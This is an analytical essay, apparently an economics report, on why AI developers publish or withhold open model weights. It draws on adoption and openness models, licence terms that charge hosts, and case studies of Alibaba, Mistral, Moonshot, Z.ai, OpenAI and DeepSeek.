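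According to Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, an investor's blog post, open-weight models now account for 69.1% of the text that OpenRouter can attribute to either open or closed models. Closed models had the larger share of both text and spending in 2025, and they probably still have the larger share of spending. If they still cost six times as much, their 30.9% of the text would bring in about 73% of the spending.

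### Gains that arrive with the next model

Several firms publish their weights even though they sell no large complement. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) tried to estimate what such firms gain and when. They built on the economist Leisten's theoretical argument that opening a model pays when a complementary service is profitable enough and outside developers increase demand for it. They added the possibility that outside developers also help the firm build a better next model.

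Their data cover 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI between July 2023 and October 2025. For each month, they counted the developers on Hugging Face who had built on each model. They took quality scores and API prices from Artificial Analysis. They scored each model's openness from 0 to 1 by averaging marks for six things: its weights, its licence, its training data, its published design, how easily outsiders can fine-tune it, and how easily they can run it.

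Their theory has two stages. First the owner chooses how open to make the model, and then developers choose which model to build on. Jamison and Yu estimated the developers' choice with the equation

ln(s/s₀) = 11.1q + 6.45O − 14.92(q × O) − 0.13p + other terms

where s is the model's share of developers, s₀ the share who choose none of these models, q the quality score, O openness and p the price. The effect of openness on adoption is therefore 6.45 − 14.92q. At the median quality of 0.17, raising openness by 0.1 goes with about 48% more developers, relative to those who choose none. The effect shrinks as quality rises, and above a score of 0.43 it turns negative. Jamison and Yu suggest that strong models are too large for most developers to run themselves, so openness is worth less to them.

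A second equation describes the next model's quality:

q′ = 0.51q + 0.0005E + 0.034 ln(size)

where E is the number of developers who built on the current model. A hundred more developers go with a rise of 0.05 in the next model's quality, which is large next to the median of 0.17. The owner could benefit from their published training recipes and data, and from the faults they report.

The owner weighs all this when it sets openness. At the best level, a little more openness must cost as much as it brings in:

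κO = φX₁ + νX₂

The left side is the extra cost, which includes help to imitators. X₁ is the number of extra developers gained now, and φ is what each is worth. X₂ is the resulting improvement in the next model, and ν is the value of that improvement. Jamison and Yu preliminarily estimate that short-term gains cover less than half of the immediate costs, and that firms accept the remaining cost for the sake of later adoption. In separate estimates of the short-term value for four firms, only Alibaba's was clearly above zero. The results for DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral could have been due to chance.

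Jamison and Yu never observed any firm's costs or revenue, though. They assumed that firms choose openness to maximise profit, and worked out which costs would make the observed choices sensible. They started the calculation with φ at 2.5, but the later step returned 0.03, and feeding that value back in made the calculation unstable. With starting values of 1 and 5, they still concluded that firms must expect long-term gains, but their cost estimates changed greatly. The long-term and short-term parts of the calculation are also hard to separate, because X₂ is just X₁ multiplied by the quality of the next model and some constants. The estimated effect of outside developers on that quality is based on 62 pairs of models and is significant only at the 10% level.

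The sample also contains no closed models. Every model in it scored full marks for its weights, so the differences in openness come from licences, documentation and ease of use. The study therefore explains little about why OpenAI keeps a flagship model closed. Some of the marks also look doubtful. For example, DeepSeek-R1 gets half marks for its licence, although DeepSeek published it under the MIT licence, which the scoring rules rate as fully open. The finding that openness attracts more developers to weaker models depends on fewer assumptions, and it gives firms a reason to open small models first.

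### When openness helps a customer leave

Jamison and Yu treat adoption as a benefit that stays with the model's owner, but a customer who has learned to use one open model may find it easier to move to another. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds a theory around this risk, with a developer, an app maker that adapts the developer's model for its own users, and a rival developer that enters in the second of two periods.

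In the first period the developer sets a fee w₁, which can be high or low, and an openness level η₁. The app maker earns θ for each unit of use, pays the fee, and chooses how much work Q₁ to put into the app. More work makes a better app, which people use more. The work costs cQ₁²/(1 + η₁), so openness makes it cheaper. The app maker's most profitable choice is

Q₁ = (1 + η₁)(θ − w₁)/(2c)

In the second period the app maker can stay or switch. If it stays, its experience with the model makes further work cheaper by a factor of 1 + kQ₁, where k measures how much it learns from use. If it switches, the code and documentation that the first developer published make the rival's model cheaper to adapt, by a factor of 1 + η₁. Both developers charge the low fee in this period and are as open as possible, since there is no later period to protect. The app maker therefore stays only if

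kQ₁ ≥ η₁

Putting in the value of Q₁ gives the most openness a developer can allow while keeping its customer:

η₁ ≤ k(θ − w₁)/(2c − k(θ − w₁))

The developer now has three sensible strategies. Under "Harvest" it opens fully, charges the high fee and lets the app maker leave later. Under "Defend" it charges the high fee and limits openness enough to keep the app maker. Under "Dominate" it charges the low fee so that the app maker uses the model more and learns more, which lets the developer be more open without losing the app maker.

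In one example, Xu and colleagues set θ = 5, c = 1, fees of 2.5 or 0.5, and a maximum openness of 1.5. Their formulas then give the following profits for the developer.

| Learning, k | Harvest | Defend | Dominate | Best choice | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.81 | 6.79 | 5.08 | Harvest | 1.50 |
| 0.20 | 7.81 | 7.92 | 7.16 | Defend | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 7.81 | 8.64 | 9.00 | Dominate | 1.29 |

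A developer that cannot keep its customers opens fully because it has no reason to restrict openness. One that can barely keep them restricts openness sharply. When customers become strongly attached through use, the developer can be more open again, though not completely. With these numbers, the changes occur at k = 0.19 and k = 0.24.

In the illustration, a law requiring full openness would move a developer from Dominate to Harvest and raise its fee from 0.5 to 2.5. At k = 0.25, the app maker would do less work in the first period and more in the second. Xu and colleagues call the result an openness trap if the early loss to society outweighs the later gain. With their numbers, the trap occurs only when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the highest value they allow.

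The theory assumes that the developer still sets the price of its own service after opening the model, and that nobody else offers the same model for less. This is a strong assumption, because Nagle and Yue's prices show that competition among hosts makes open models cheap. The theory also treats openness as a sliding scale that includes documentation and tools, so a low level of openness need not mean closed weights. Its most useful claim is that ease of switching matters. James Betker's observation that the same tools now work with almost any model suggests a low k, and if so the theory favours opening. An extension to the theory also shows that a developer has more trouble keeping its customer when experience carries over to a rival's model.

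### Alibaba

Xu and colleagues use Alibaba as their example of a firm that publishes models and also sells hosted versions. Alibaba has a large cloud business and has changed its policy on releasing the weights of its flagship models several times.

| Date | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Qwen3, up to 235 billion weights | Published, Apache licence |
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Max | Kept closed |
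| April 2026 | Qwen 3.6 Plus | Kept closed |
| By mid-2026 | Qwen3.7-Max | Kept closed |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max, 2.4 trillion weights | Published with fewer features, restricted licence |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-27B | Published, Apache licence |
| November 2026 | Qwen4-Max, 2.4 trillion weights | Kept closed, smaller versions to follow |

Closing Qwen3-Max was largely consistent with how Alibaba released its other models. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, describes Qwen3.8 as the first release to open a Max-class model. Until then, Alibaba had sold its largest models through its cloud and published smaller ones, including models from the Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 series. It most likely kept the largest models closed in spring 2026 because it was selling them and customers would pay the most for them.

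The exception came while Alibaba was competing with Moonshot. Three days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, *Alibaba says Qwen3.8 is the world’s No.2 AI model* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Alibaba had previewed a model it ranked second only to Claude Fable 5, without showing benchmarks or releasing weights. When Alibaba launched the model on 3 August, the Kimi K3 weights had been public for a week. Alibaba promised to release its own weights the following week, according to *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models, lowering costs for global developers* (Zhang, 2026). It had done so by 14 August, when it also released the weights of the small Qwen3.8-27B, according to 钛媒体's *阿里开源Qwen3.8，千问大模型全球下载超30亿次*. The mid-sized Qwen3.8-Flash followed on 26 August, as Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Releases Smaller, Cost-Effective Qwen AI Model* (2026) reported the next day.

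Alibaba left some features out of its open flagship model. The open version accepts only text and always reasons at length before answering, whereas the hosted version also accepts images, can skip the reasoning and has built-in tools. The open model's licence also puts conditions on model providers above a certain size, according to Vercel, which sells access to many models. The missing features and the licence conditions steer customers towards Alibaba's own service and make it less likely that another cloud company earns most of the money from the model. Few outsiders could run the open model anyway. Its Hugging Face page at one point showed 978 downloads in a month, while the Qwen models together have passed three billion downloads.

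On 16 November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, contrasted this with earlier Qwen flagships, although Qwen3.8-Max was the only earlier Max model with open weights. According to 钛媒体's *阿里正式发布Qwen4*, Alibaba said it would publish the small and mid-sized Qwen4 models.

Alibaba's cloud business seems the obvious explanation for why it opens its model weights. In the quarter to 30 September 2026 its cloud and computing division took in 61 billion yuan, against 4.4 billion for its AI labs and apps, according to 凤凰网's *股价巨震，阿里业绩出炉，AI、算力业务爆发* (2026). Cloud sales to outside customers rose by 64% in a year, and Telecompaper's *Alibaba revenue jumps 10% in September quarter on AI cloud growth* reports the company's view that demand for AI products caused most of the growth. Alibaba is also spending heavily on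 capacity that it needs to fill. Its capital spending rose by 60%, and EconoTimes' *Alibaba Cloud Revenue Jumps 53% as Spending Deepens Cash Outflow* (2026) reports that its free cash flow became more negative.

But Alibaba had this cloud business in every row of the table, so the business alone cannot explain why the policy changed. Its growth cannot explain the change either, because Alibaba's revenue from AI products has at least doubled year on year for thirteen quarters in a row, through periods with closed flagships and one with an open flagship. The accounts also do not show how much of the 17.9 billion yuan from AI products in the latest quarter came from access to models and how much from rented computing.

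A cloud company can use a strong model to attract customers by keeping it exclusive to its own cloud, or by publishing it and hoping that people rent the company's computing to run it. Exclusivity works only if customers cannot get something as good elsewhere. In August they could download Kimi K3, so a closed Qwen3.8-Max would have drawn few customers away from other clouds. This explains the reopening fairly well.

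This explanation fits November less well. Qwen4-Max came first on four of the sixteen benchmarks that Alibaba published, and Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or Kimi K3.1 led on the rest, according to the Korean summary *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). Customers could still download Kimi K3, so Alibaba again had a strong open rival, but this time it kept its own weights closed.

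A competitor could learn more from the weights of Qwen4-Max than from those of Qwen3.8. Alibaba built Qwen3.8 on the design of Qwen3.5, which was already public. For Qwen4-Max it redesigned three main parts of the network, and the cost of an average task on its own office-work benchmark fell from $4.43 to $1.67. Publishing the weights would let rivals study and copy the design, which is Alibaba's main advantage on price. The term H in the sum was therefore probably higher in November than in August. Alibaba has not given this as its reason for withholding the weights, and it may want to earn from the model first and open it later.

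### NVIDIA, IBM and Google

NVIDIA comes closest to the chip maker in the invented example, since it sells most of the chips that run large AI models. It benefits from free models no matter who trains them. On 27 August, within weeks of Alibaba's release, NVIDIA (2026) published a compressed version of the 2.4-trillion-weight Qwen3.8, free for commercial use. Its competitor AMD did the same for its own chips in *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B-Quark-MXFP4*, which includes instructions for running the model on them. Neither company earns a fee from Alibaba's model, but both spent engineers' time making it run well on their hardware.

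A chip maker gains less from training its own open model if firms such as Alibaba and Moonshot publish good ones at their own expense, because it gets the extra chip sales anyway. NVIDIA nevertheless trains the Nemotron models and publishes their weights and much of their training data. That makes sense if it doubts that others will keep publishing, or if it wants some leading open models to be designed around its chips. It has less reason to build a model that beats all others, because the closed developers are among its largest customers.

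IBM sells software and consulting, mostly to large companies, and publishes its Granite models under the Apache licence. Like Alibaba, it also sells a hosted version, through its watsonx.ai service. A bank that tries Granite for free may later pay IBM to install and maintain it, so it is plausible that the free models increase demand for IBM's services. But Granite models are small and far from the frontier, and IBM would earn little from selling access to them. Its decision to publish them fits the theory of complements and the rule about trailing firms equally well.

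Google is harder for the theory to explain. It designs AI chips, rents out computing and earns most of its money from advertising, so it has more possible complements than almost any other developer. Yet it keeps its flagship Gemini models closed and publishes the weights of the smaller Gemma models. Gemini is good enough to draw customers to Google's cloud, and Google's own products can use it without the weights being public. If Google published the weights, Amazon and Microsoft could also rent out computing to run Gemini, and Google would have to share sales that it now keeps. Owning a cloud therefore predicts openness only when the firm's model is too weak or too easy to replace to attract customers on its own.

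### OpenAI from GPT-2 to gpt-oss

OpenAI had nothing to sell in 2019, when it published GPT-2's weights. In 2020 it launched a paid API with GPT-3 and kept the model's weights private. It published no new language model's weights from then until August 2025, although it released the weights of other models that earned it little, such as the speech-recognition model Whisper in 2022. OpenAI's stated worry about GPT-2 was misuse, which could also have been a reason to close GPT-3. But OpenAI closed its language models when it started to sell access, as Meta did in 2026.

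OpenAI returned to open weights with gpt-oss, a pair of models with about 120 billion and 20 billion weights. It released them under the Apache licence after testing how dangerous outsiders could make them. The larger model was roughly as good as o4-mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper models at the time, and well behind the new flagship, GPT-5. The release therefore put at risk some of OpenAI's income from its cheaper models but almost none from its flagship.

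In return, OpenAI reached customers its API could not serve, such as companies that must keep data on their own machines. Anyone could host gpt-oss, so Amazon could offer an OpenAI model on its cloud for the first time. These gains did not depend on the model being the best available, and Jamison and Yu's estimates suggest that openness attracts developers most strongly to weaker models. A firm that makes its money selling access to models can therefore profit from publishing a weaker one, as long as few of its paying customers would accept it in place of the flagship.

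The size of that group of customers limits how good the open model can be. If OpenAI published a model close to its flagship, it would put at risk the part of its income that Nagle and Yue's price gap measures. Releasing the flagship's weights would therefore be strong evidence that something other than sales drove the decision. Another model like gpt-oss is what one would expect from its business.

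## How AI start-ups pay for training

OpenAI could give away gpt-oss because customers were paying for better models that it kept closed. A start-up with only one good model has no better one to sell. If it publishes the weights, other companies can sell the same model, but if it keeps them private, it has to win customers from better-known rivals with bigger budgets.

Each generation of models costs more to train. The French company Mistral's first model, in 2023, had 7 billion weights, its 2024 flagship had 123 billion, and the one it published in October 2026 has about a trillion. Moonshot's models grew from one trillion weights to 2.8 trillion in a year. Size is only a rough guide to training cost, but a company that grows its models this fast has to find most of the money before the previous generation has earned it. Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, told analysts in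 2025, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." RedMonk, which reports the remark, calls open weights a tactic rather than a business model.

### Undercutting and impatience

An invented example shows how hosting companies can undercut a developer that releases its weights. Suppose a model costs $1 to run per million tokens, and the developer expects to sell 200 trillion tokens before the model is out of date. To recover $100 million of training costs, it must charge $1.50 per million tokens. A hosting company that downloaded the weights has no training costs to recover and can charge $1.10. If the developer matches that price and still sells 200 trillion tokens, it recovers only $20 million of its training costs.

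A release delay, skill at running the model and customers who prefer to buy from the developer give it some protection, but not for long if the hosts are competent.

Investors matter because the terms in the sum arrive at different times. A firm that publishes its weights loses revenue (R) at once, while much of the gain from adoption (A) comes with later models. An owner who wants a yearly return of r values a gain that arrives in t years at

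A / (1 + r)ᵗ

Suppose releasing a model's weights costs a firm $70 million now and brings in $120 million two years later. An owner who wants a 10% annual return values the later gain at $99 million today and would release the weights. A venture fund that wants 40% values it at $61 million and would rather keep the model closed. A company that runs out of cash before then gets none of the gain, regardless of the return its owners want.

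ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* (April 2026) argues that Chinese labs released closed models that spring because they had far less money than American labs and needed paying customers. Gulf investors, for instance, had put about $100 million into Z.ai and MiniMax and about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. The argument was sound for most of these companies, but DeepSeek has since raised more than $20 billion, so not every Chinese lab is still short of money. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) was more cautious, finding that Chinese firms were trying several ways to make money from the adoption of open models and that nobody knew which would last.

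### Mistral

Mistral has tried nearly every release policy in its three and a half years. Arthur Mensch, formerly of Google DeepMind, founded it in Paris in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, both formerly of Meta.

| Date | Main releases | Terms for the weights | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Mistral 7B, Mixtral | Published, Apache licence | €105 million raised in June, €385 million in December |
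| February 2024 | Mistral Large | Kept closed | A small investment from Microsoft |
| May to July 2024 | Codestral, Large 2 | Published, commercial use only by agreement | €600 million raised in June |
| January to May 2025 | Codestral 25.01, Medium 3 | Kept closed | Revenue of about $20 million a year |
| December 2025 | Large 3 | Published, Apache licence | €1.7 billion raised in September |
| April 2026 | Medium 3.5 | Published, modified MIT licence | Revenue of about $400 million a year |
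| October 2026 | Large 4 | Published after 23 days, hosts need a licence | €3 billion raised in September |

Investors paid for Mistral's first open models. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Mistral AI*, the company raised its first €105 million about a month after it began operating, when it had no model to show. Mistral 7B and Mixtral then made it famous among developers, and it raised its second round in the month Mixtral appeared. It had almost no paying customers to lose at that stage, and the attention helped it raise money and hire.

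In February 2024 Mistral launched Large, its strongest model at the time, without the weights, and sold it through its own API and Microsoft's cloud. It then let anyone download its programming model Codestral for research and testing, but businesses had to ask for a commercial licence. *Timeline of Mistral AI* records that Mistral raised €600 million in June, at a valuation of about €5.8 billion, and released Large 2 under a similar research licence in July. It continued to release small, specialised models such as Mathstral for free under the Apache licence. By then Mistral had investors to satisfy and an API to sell, and it charged businesses for the models they were willing to pay for.

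Mistral broke with that policy in December 2025, when it released Large 3. The model had 675 billion weights, much bigger than anything Mistral had published before. The European Open Source AI Index lists it under the Apache licence, which lets any host sell it.

Mistral may have opened the weights of its flagship model, Large 3, because it had found other things to sell. TIME (2026) reported that its annualised revenue from more than 100 large companies and several European governments reached $400 million in early 2026, about twenty times the figure a year earlier. In January 2026 France's armed forces ministry agreed to run Mistral's models on national infrastructure. Customers like these pay for installation, adaptation and support, and many insist on holding the weights. Mistral also rents out computing, as Alibaba does. Most of the revenue growth came before Large 3, while Mistral's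 main commercial models were closed or restricted, so the open flagship cannot have caused that growth, but the revenue may have helped Mistral afford to open it.

The other explanation is competition. By the end of 2025 anyone could download strong Chinese models for free, and Mistral would have had difficulty selling a closed Large 3 against them. Both changes came in the same year, so Mistral's releases alone cannot show which mattered more.

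Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* announced a €3 billion funding round in September 2026, led by Samsung Electronics, that valued the company at more than €21 billion. It presents open weights as part of the product, because customers who hold them do not depend on one supplier's prices or plans. This independence was a strong selling point a month later, when *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that customers in finance, manufacturing and healthcare ask first for "business continuity". In June, a US export-control directive had forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models for nearly three weeks.

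Mistral opened a paid preview of Large 4 on 6 October and released the weights on 29 October, having promised them by the end of the month. By then it had also cut its prices by about half. Cornelißen (2026), in *Mistral Large 4*, gives $1.36 per million input tokens and $4.18 per million output tokens at the start of the preview, and $0.70 and $2.10 after the release. Rival open models are a likelier cause of the cut than competition from other hosts of Large 4, since those hosts need Mistral's permission. Artificial Analysis had found that the preview cost more than four times as much per task as open models of similar ability.

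Even at the lower price, Large 4 is hard to justify on general ability. It scored 26 on the fifth version of the Intelligence Index and cost $2.06 per task, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 32 and cost $0.60. It does better in programming, where Mistral reports that it narrowly beats every other open model on two benchmarks. Otherwise, Mistral depends on buyers who want a European model. This is a reason to expect it to keep publishing weights, because a closed European model would be worth less to those buyers.

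### Moonshot and Z.ai

Moonshot, by contrast, started with a closed product, the Kimi chatbot, which it launched in 2023. It published the weights of its first flagship, the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, in July 2025, half a year after DeepSeek's R1 had shown how much attention an open model could attract. K2's licence was close to the MIT licence, with the added condition that products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the model's name.

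A year later, Moonshot added a charge for companies that host K3. Cornelißen explains that these companies need a separate agreement with Moonshot once their group's revenue passes $20 million. Very large products must still display the name, and most other businesses can use the model freely.

The timing makes sense because Moonshot was then short of computing capacity and turning new subscribers away. A company in that position loses little when other hosts serve those customers, and a licence fee lets it earn something from them. The shortage also gives a reason why Moonshot did not close K3, since it could not have served the customers that closing would have kept from other hosts. That reason will weaken as Moonshot adds capacity.

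The next release gave little sign of further tightening. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* described the new model as open-weight at launch, and the weights followed 12 days later, compared with ten for K3. Two extra days are too few to mean much, and Moonshot had safety work to do. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed hacking data before releasing the weights.

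Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu, grew out of Tsinghua University and is the clearest example of cost pressure. According to the prospectus for its January 2026 listing in Hong Kong, it spent about 2.2 billion yuan on research in 2024, about seven times its revenue of about 310 million. Within a few months of listing, it released GLM-5-Turbo, a closed variant of its open GLM-5 model. ChinaTalk interpreted this and Alibaba's closed releases in the same weeks as a sign that Chinese labs were turning away from openness.

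After closing a side product, Z.ai kept its main models open. It published GLM-5.1, GLM-5.2 and then GLM-5.3, which Nolan describes as widely considered the best open model in the world until the autumn. A start-up can earn money from a hosted variant while its open flagship serves as advertising, so treating every closed release as a change of policy would have produced a wrong forecast for Z.ai.

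### A licence that charges hosts

Moonshot and Mistral let nearly everyone use K3 and Large 4 for free, but charge companies that resell access to them. Alibaba's licence for its open flagship model is similar.

Mistral's version has no revenue threshold. Any company that sells "model as a service", directly or through an affiliate, needs Mistral's permission for all commercial use of Large 4. The licence defines such a service as one in which outsiders reach the model through an API or hosted endpoint and have meaningful control over its inputs, settings or training data. A company may run Large 4 internally, or build it into a particular function of its software, without permission. Cornelißen points out that the distinction is unclear for products that let customers type almost any request, such as a general assistant.

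These terms are easier to enforce than most because hosts advertise what they sell and are few enough to sue, while no one can monitor millions of private downloads. The terms also don't affect most adopters, so the developer keeps most of A while recovering part of R.

The weakness of charging hosts a fee is that its size depends on the model's lead over freely licensed ones, just as a closed model's price depends on its lead over open ones. A host will pay no more than the extra its customers would pay for the model over the best one it can offer without a fee. DeepSeek charges hosts no licence fee, so Mistral can charge them only for what Large 4 does better, such as programming, or for being European. Moonshot was in a stronger position when K3 was the best open model, but it will lose that position whenever a rival publishes a better one on easier terms.

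Mistral charged every commercial user under its 2024 research licence. Under its 2026 licence it charges only hosts, which suggests that it found the broader charge wasn't worth the lost adoption.

### What software companies did before

Software companies faced the same problem earlier. They published their code, cloud companies sold it as a hosted service, and the original developers received little of the revenue. Four well-known software companies tightened their licences in response.

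| Company | Restricted | What prompted it | How rivals responded | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MongoDB (database) | October 2018 | Cloud companies sold hosted versions | Amazon built a compatible service | Still restricted |
| Elastic (search) | January 2021 | Amazon sold a hosted version under Elastic's product name | Amazon started its own version, OpenSearch | Open-source option added in August 2024 |
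| HashiCorp (cloud management) | August 2023 | Smaller firms built competing products on its code | They started OpenTofu | Still restricted, and IBM bought the company |
| Redis (data storage) | March 2024 | Cloud companies sold hosted versions | Amazon, Google and Oracle backed Valkey | Open-source option added in May 2025 |

MongoDB's new licence required anyone who offered the database as a service to publish the code of everything that ran the service. No large cloud company would do that, so in practice these companies had to make a deal with MongoDB or stop offering the database. Elastic and Redis offered the same licence alongside one that barred competing hosted services. HashiCorp's licence forbade using its code in competing products, but each version becomes open source after four years.

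Elastic and Redis loosened their licences again for different reasons. Elastic's founder, Shay Banon, wrote in 2024 that the restriction had worked, since Amazon was committed to its own version and customers no longer confused the two. Redis was under more pressure because Valkey won the backing of the largest cloud companies within days and drew away developers. Redis's original author also rejoined the company and argued for going back. Both companies added the AGPL rather than returning to their old permissive licences. The AGPL requires anyone who offers a changed version over a network to publish the changes. MongoDB had used it until 2018, then dropped it as too weak to stop the cloud companies.

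The parallel holds for the cause, since in all four cases outsiders sold a company's work at a price that did not include the cost of creating it, as hosts do with Kimi K3. All four companies restricted their licences but kept publishing their code. Moonshot and Mistral have done the same with weights, and this precedent suggests that a start-up under pressure will tighten its licence before it stops publishing.

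The parallel is much weaker after the licence changes. When Redis changed its licence, rivals took the last free version and kept improving it, so the company had to compete with its own former product. Doing the same with an AI model is expensive. Anyone may keep and adapt the freely licensed Kimi K2, but bringing it up to the level of K3 would cost roughly as much as a new model. Few outsiders have contributed to model weights, so few feel that a company has taken their work private.

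A model company's customers can switch models easily, whereas a business may need months to move its data out of MongoDB. In the six years after MongoDB restricted its licence, its revenue grew from under $300 million a year to about $2 billion, and customers who had built their systems around the database contributed a lot to that growth. Mistral and Moonshot cannot count on keeping customers this way. Model companies have also eased their restrictions faster. MiniMax relaxed its ban on commercial use after two months, while Redis took 13 months to reverse course and Elastic took more than three years.

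### DeepSeek

DeepSeek has never faced the same pressure in making this calculation. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 and paid for it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer, which trades Chinese shares by computer. For three years it had no outside investors to satisfy. In the formula above, its owner had a low r.

DeepSeek's licences became freer while those of its rivals tightened. It published V3 in December 2024 under its own licence, which allowed commercial use but barred certain purposes, including military use. R1 came out a month later under the MIT licence, and DeepSeek explicitly allowed other developers to train models on R1's outputs. It used the MIT licence again for V4-Pro in April 2026. Mistral counts V4.1 Flash, the model behind DeepSeek's service this autumn, among the leading open models.

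DeepSeek also gives away software that helps others compete with its own service. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that in early December DeepSeek released the software it uses to run V4.1 Flash for its own customers. Another host with the same chips can use it to serve the model about as efficiently as DeepSeek does. A company worried about being undercut would have kept this software private even if it published the weights.

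DeepSeek puts its service's revenue at 118 yuan per chip per hour at off-peak prices, according to 叶 (2026) in *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码*. At that rate, a chip that was busy all year would bring in about 1 million yuan. That is before the cost of the chip, electricity and staff, and no service keeps its chips busy all the time.

### DeepSeek's new investors

DeepSeek began to take outside money in 2026. Dina (2026), in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*, reported that Liang put in the controlling share of the first round, in June, and that Tencent and the battery maker CATL were the largest outside backers. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* put a second, larger round at nearly $16 billion. The change appeared in China's company register in November.

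The register does not give the price. *DeepSeek千亿融资落地* (刘, 2026) cites reports of 105.5 billion yuan at a valuation of 615.5 billion, up from about 330 billion in June, and notes that DeepSeek has not commented. DeepSeek's registered capital rose from 16.4 to 19.9 million yuan, so the new shareholder owns 17.4% of the company. The reported amount is 17.1% of the reported valuation, which is consistent with the register.

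Whether this money changes the forecast depends first on who controls DeepSeek. The 31 new backers invested through a partnership run by a company that Liang owns 99% of, so they share in the profits and he keeps control. IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) cites an estimate that Liang still owns 67.42% of DeepSeek directly and indirectly, just above the two-thirds of votes that Chinese company law requires for the most important decisions.

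Some of DeepSeek's investors also gain in their own businesses when a strong model is free, much as NVIDIA does. Tencent, China Mobile and China Telecom sell cloud computing, and the phone maker Vivo, the appliance maker Midea and the food-delivery company Meituan can build a model into what they sell. If DeepSeek charged hosts a licence fee, the usual first step away from openness, some of its shareholders would have to pay it. State-owned investors supplied 27% of the round, and their interests are partly political.

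Investment funds such as IDG and Boyu also took part, and they want to sell their shares at a profit. 刘 reports that DeepSeek hired its first finance chief in September and is said to be preparing to list in Shanghai in 2027, although Liang used to say he was in no hurry. A listed company has to explain its profits to public shareholders every few months. Z.ai and MiniMax both listed in January 2026, and by April each had restricted a release, Z.ai with GLM-5-Turbo and MiniMax with the licence for M2.7. Both soon published strong models on easier terms, so the restrictions look more like experiments with charging than a lasting change, though this precedent comes from only two companies.

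If investors expect yearly profits of a thirtieth of DeepSeek's valuation, the company has to earn about 20 billion yuan. At 118 yuan of revenue per chip per hour, half of it profit, DeepSeek would need about 40,000 chips running day and night. That is a large service but not an absurd one, so DeepSeek could in principle justify its valuation without closing its models, provided that customers keep using its service rather than other hosts.

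The new money probably makes an open release of DeepSeek's next flagship slightly more likely, since the company can pay for training for longer without charging for the model. DeepSeek repeated in a risk policy published on 3 December that it will keep releasing weights, according to 刘 (2026) in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. The forecast is less certain from 2027, and the licence is the first thing to watch.

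### Do founders' beliefs predict anything?

Liang has said for years that he believes in openness. In a 2024 interview with the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, he argued that keeping a model closed gives only a brief advantage and that DeepSeek's real strength was its staff. He said the company would not close its models. In May 2026 he told investors that his aim was still artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things people can (Jiang 2026, *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*). A founder who cares more about research than profit has less reason to charge for models.

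Other founders and chief executives have said similar things but acted differently. Zuckerberg championed open models in 2024 but kept Muse Spark closed in 2026, even though he controls most of Meta's votes, so no investor could have forced him to. Baidu's Robin Li argued for closed models before he opened Ernie 4.5. Mensch said in *Mistral releases open weights for Mistral Large 4, providing sovereign control* (Dotson, 2026) that open source keeps advanced AI from being controlled by a few companies, but he also ran Mistral when it kept Large and Medium 3 closed.

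A founder's statements in favour of openness are therefore weak evidence while openness is also good for business, because a founder who didn't believe in it would say the same. Actions against a company's commercial interest are better evidence. After R1's worldwide success in January 2025, DeepSeek was the most famous lab in China and could have charged for its next models, but it kept publishing them under the MIT licence. It has now published its serving software as well. Mensch's record is mixed. Mistral closed its best models when it was short of revenue and opened them again when it had some, so its accounts are a better guide to its next release than his speeches. For DeepSeek, Liang's beliefs deserve more weight because he has the votes and the money to act on them, but nobody has yet seen him choose between openness and a large profit.

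## What governments want from open models

Liang Wenfeng can outvote DeepSeek's investors, but he still has to consider what the Chinese government wants. Every large AI firm has to consider governments in a similar way. So far, governments have influenced the release of weights mostly without legislation.

Officials can invest in a firm, which helps pay for its next model. They can praise it, which raises P by helping it hire and win customers at home. They can also buy from it. Ministries and armies often insist on running a model on their own machines, so their orders favour firms that hand over weights. If officials don't want a model published, they can tell the firm's executives privately or threaten to keep the firm out of a market. These warnings raise L, the expected legal cost. A threat against foreign models raises A for domestic firms, because customers would need a replacement.

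Government opposition can change more decisions than government support, because a government can threaten a firm with a loss much larger than the value of its goodwill. Suppose that publishing a model would gain one firm $30 million, gain a second $10 million and lose a third $10 million. Official goodwill worth $20 million to each firm would change only the third firm's decision. A threat of prosecution with an expected cost of $50 million would stop the other two from publishing.

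### Chinese support after DeepSeek

The Chinese government promoted "open source" in its 2017 national AI plan, before modern chatbots existed. The phrase then meant sharing technology across industries (Webster 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). According to Interconnects' *On China's open source AI trajectory*, AI was probably a fringe issue for the government until DeepSeek's success, and companies chose openness themselves to catch up with American rivals and gain market share quickly.

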